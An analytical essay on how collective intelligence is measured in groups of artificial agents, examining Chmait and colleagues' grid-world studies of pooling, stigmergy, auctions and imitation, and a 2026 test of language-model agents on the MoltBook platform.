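The 2010 test never repeats an environment, but the Q-learning and Sarsa agents of 2016 must train for 100 rounds on the same pattern that the researchers then use to score them. Their tables are organised by cell and iteration number, so what they learn would be useless for any other pattern. Their scores therefore measure how well they remember the pattern, while the local search agents encounter it for the first time. This makes it hard to compare the two types fairly.

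A group of learners may have had more practice than the isolated learners it is compared with, although this comparison looks fairer because both train. One agent trains for 100 rounds of 50 moves, so on a 10-by-10 grid it can update at most 5,000 of the Q-table's 45,000 entries, or 11%. If ten agents each train for 100 rounds on a shared table, they make 50,000 updates. On a 30-by-30 grid, the table has 405,000 entries, so one agent can update at most 1.2% of them and ten agents at most 12%.

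The researchers don't specify in the paper or the thesis how they counted a group's training. Chmait writes that the members all learn "simultaneously", which suggests that each member trained for 100 rounds. The group would then have ten times the practice of an isolated learner, and a fair comparison would need a single agent trained for 1,000 rounds. The researchers don't report testing one. If it matched the group, the group's advantage would come from extra practice rather than from anything specific to groups. Still, ten agents can gather this experience in a tenth of the time, which is an advantage when time is short.

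The printed training procedure also seems inconsistent with the reported scores. Untried actions keep their high starting value, so an agent that picks the highest value in its table will choose an action it has never tried. After so little training, nearly every state has untried actions, so the agent should score about as badly as the random agent. But isolated Q-learning agents scored 0.25 on the small grid. The program probably ignores untried actions during scoring, or differs from the printed version in some other way. Someone would have to check the released code to find out.

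### Ten agents, one discovery

Chmait and colleagues write that the score of the whole is "more than the sum of its parts". Because the score is an average, this means that agents in contact earn more per agent than isolated agents do. They also earn more in total. On the largest grid, ten pooling agents earn about 2.1 per iteration, while ten isolated agents earn about 0.4.

Much of this difference depends on Good giving its full reward to every agent in its cell, however many there are. Until a pooling group sees Good or Evil, its agents move at random, just as isolated agents do, so pooling should do little to speed up the first discovery. It helps afterward, because the other nine agents can come and collect the same reward. If the agents had to split the reward, those nine would add nothing to the group's total. In a search for a lost hiker, where the first discovery is what matters,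 pooling might have almost no advantage.

For other tasks, the average is the right measure. Chmait describes Λ* as an abstraction of two problems: searching for a moving target and choosing a nest when only one is best. All the members of a colony have to reach the new nest, so one ant's discovery helps little until the others know about it.

The study also leaves out the drawbacks of working together and the benefits of specialising. Sending messages carries no penalty, and no task requires members to do different jobs. Casadei distinguishes collectives, whose members are largely alike, from composites, whose parts have specific functions. The study's groups are collectives. A surgical team is closer to a composite, and the scores don't measure how well such a team would do.

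The researchers were aware of this gap and proposed several extensions:

- Good could pay out only when two or more agents are near it in the same iteration, so that finding it alone would earn nothing.
- Agents could lift and move an object together, or schedule a set of jobs.
- Agents could search a landscape with many good spots but only one best spot. Chmait built a version of this task but reports no scores for it.
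- Agents could use up the rewards they collect, which would make them compete.

Chmait adds that a robust test should detect cases where acting as a group does harm. One example is the tragedy of the commons, in which individuals deplete a resource they all depend on. That cannot happen in Λ*, because Good never runs out.

### Can communication replace sight?

If the score mainly reflects how quickly information about Good reaches each agent, agents should gain from seeing farther as well as from communicating more. Chmait, Dowe, Green and Li compared the two in *Observation, Communication and Intelligence in Agent-Based Systems* (2015), a chapter of Chmait's thesis. They put 20 local search agents in a Λ* grid for 200 iterations and varied how far the agents could see and how far they could communicate. They tested 24 settings for each, which gave 576 combinations, and averaged 1,000 runs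 of every combination.

The thesis gives these settings in bits, from 0.04 to 10.84. The printed formula, the base-2 logarithm of the number of cells in range, gives different values, such as 3.17 bits for nine cells. The thesis's figures do match the share of a 50-by-50 grid that is in range, multiplied by the 11.28 bits needed to locate Good. If the researchers calculated them this way, the ranges run from 3-by-3 to 49-by-49 cells.

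Agents that could see only 3-by-3 cells scored as follows:

| Method | Communication over 3-by-3 cells | Communication over 49-by-49 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Stigmergy | 0.0486 | 0.0506 |
| Auction among agents in range | 0.0879 | 0.3487 |
| Imitation of an expert in range | 0.1319 | 0.7978 |

In auctions, communication made up for much of what the agents could not see. Agents with the shortest communication range needed to see an area of about 27 by 27 cells to do as well as short-sighted agents with the longest communication range.

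The imitation result supports the view that poor access to the expert held back the imitators in the 2016 study. In the 2015 study, an agent could copy the expert whenever the expert was within communication range, and agents also passed on what they saw.

With stigmergy, more communication could lower the score. Agents that saw 13-by-13 cells scored 0.1715 when their marks covered 3-by-3 cells, 0.3216 when the marks covered 23-by-23, and 0.1517 when they covered 49-by-49. Chmait concludes that marks work best when they are neither too narrow nor too broad. A mark that covers almost the whole grid gives agents little idea of where to go.

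The researchers also took every pair of different ranges and tested whether agents did better using the larger one for sight or for communication. Using it for communication was better in 272 of 276 pairs for auctions and 274 for imitation, but in only 11 for stigmergy. Chmait concedes that counting cells is a simplified way to measure information. A message about the best reward in view can be far more useful than seeing the same number of cells, most of which are empty.

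### What an average can hide

A single score also averages over tasks of different difficulty, and Chmait warns that it predicts performance at any particular difficulty poorly. A further paper by the Monash team, which won the Kurzweil Best Paper Prize at a 2017 conference on artificial general intelligence, offers a formula for the probability that an agent answers a question correctly:

P = 1/m + e^(−D/α) × (1 − 1/m).

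Here m is the number of possible answers, D is the difficulty of the question and α is the agent's ability. P is close to 1 on a very easy question and falls to 1/m, the chance of guessing right, on a very hard one.

To estimate ability, the team gave nine simple programs the C-test, a test of continuing letter series. For example, a, a, z, c, y, e, x continues with g. They multiplied each program's score by 28, a number they chose partly to make the formula fit the scores. One program had an estimated ability of 11.28. With three possible answers, the formula gives it a 61% chance of answering correctly at difficulty 10 and 45% at difficulty 20.

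Suppose three such agents vote independently, and the group is right when at least two of them are. The group is then right 66% of the time at difficulty 10 but only 42% at difficulty 20. Voting makes the group more accurate than a single agent if each agent is right more than half the time, and less accurate if each is right less often than that. The loss at difficulty 20 depends on counting a three-way split as a failure. If the group instead picked one of the three answers at random after a split, and both wrong answers were equally common, it would be right 49% of the time at that difficulty, more often than one agent alone.

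The ranking of two groups can also change with difficulty. Chmait compares a group of three agents with equal ability (11.28) to a mixed group with abilities of 4.56, 15.18 and 16.33. The mixed group scores higher on the C-test overall, by 0.51 to 0.38, but the model predicts that the equal group does better on tasks with a difficulty below about 14. These results are mostly predictions, because the team fitted the model to average scores and did not check it against measured accuracy at each difficulty. The model also applies to questions with a fixed set of answers, so it cannot correct the scores from the grid.

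### Is there a general factor?

Psychologists usually look for general intelligence by giving people many kinds of tasks and checking whether those who do well on one also tend to do well on the others. In 2010, Anita Woolley and colleagues applied this method to human groups and found a single dominant factor behind much of the variation in the groups' scores, as Barlow describes in *Clarifying the Structure of Collective Intelligence*. One of the researchers wrote in Government Executive's *The Most Intelligent Groups Aren’t Just a Bunch of Smart People* (2014) that this factor was only moderately correlated with the average intelligence of the members. According to later research that Barlow cites, individual intelligence may partly determine the factor.

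The 2016 study cannot reveal such a factor, because it has only one kind of task. Its scores do show that groups that do well on a small grid mostly do not do well on a large one. Auctions, for example, rank last of the six types of group on the 10-by-10 grid and second on the 30-by-30 grid. The rank correlation between these two grids is −0.54, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

Six groups are too few to settle the matter, but the figures don't suggest that each group has a single level of collective intelligence across tasks. This fits with Chmait and colleagues' description of collective intelligence as a function of all the factors they varied, including the difficulty of the environment.

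### Groups of language-model agents

*Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard. Under it, a group shows collective intelligence only if it does better than its best member would alone, and does so without a predefined protocol. The 2016 study's pooling groups meet the first condition on average, because their members are identical and each does worse alone. The imitating groups fail it if the oracle counts as a member, because the oracle outscores them on every grid. No group meets the second, because the researchers programmed all the protocols.

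Li and colleagues tested MoltBook, a social media platform on which more than two million language-model agents post and comment. They planted agents that posted 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard problems. More than 98% of the posts received no comments. Of the 35 that did, 11.4% received at least one correct comment, and the discussion as a whole reached the right answer in 8.6%. Two models that many of the platform's agents use, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 14.3% and 20.0% on the same questions when working alone.

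Easier tasks produced little more activity. In one, the planted agents spread the facts needed for a school maths problem over several comments. Other agents ignored 93 of the 103 problems, but 11 of their 12 attempts were correct. In another, agents only had to continue a count. They ignored 35 of the 50 posts, and only 6 of their 17 comments gave the right next number.

The MoltBook agents had no particular reason to reply, whereas the researchers put the questions directly to the models working alone. MoltBook's low scores therefore reflect a lack of participation more than an inability to reason together. In the 2016 study, the protocols made agents share information at every iteration. This difference may also explain why the two studies found different effects of group size. Most of the 2016 groups improved as they grew from 5 to 70 agents, because new members contributed information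 that others could use. MoltBook's two million agents seldom respond to each other, so they gain little from their numbers.

Language-model teams with designed protocols more closely resemble the 2016 groups, but some that Kim and colleagues tested did worse than a single agent. One likely reason is that language-model agents can pass on mistakes and must use part of their effort to read messages, while information in Λ* is accurate and takes no effort to share. Evidence from language-model agents gives more support to the advantage of full connection, although the 2026 experiments on it measured consensus rather than reward.
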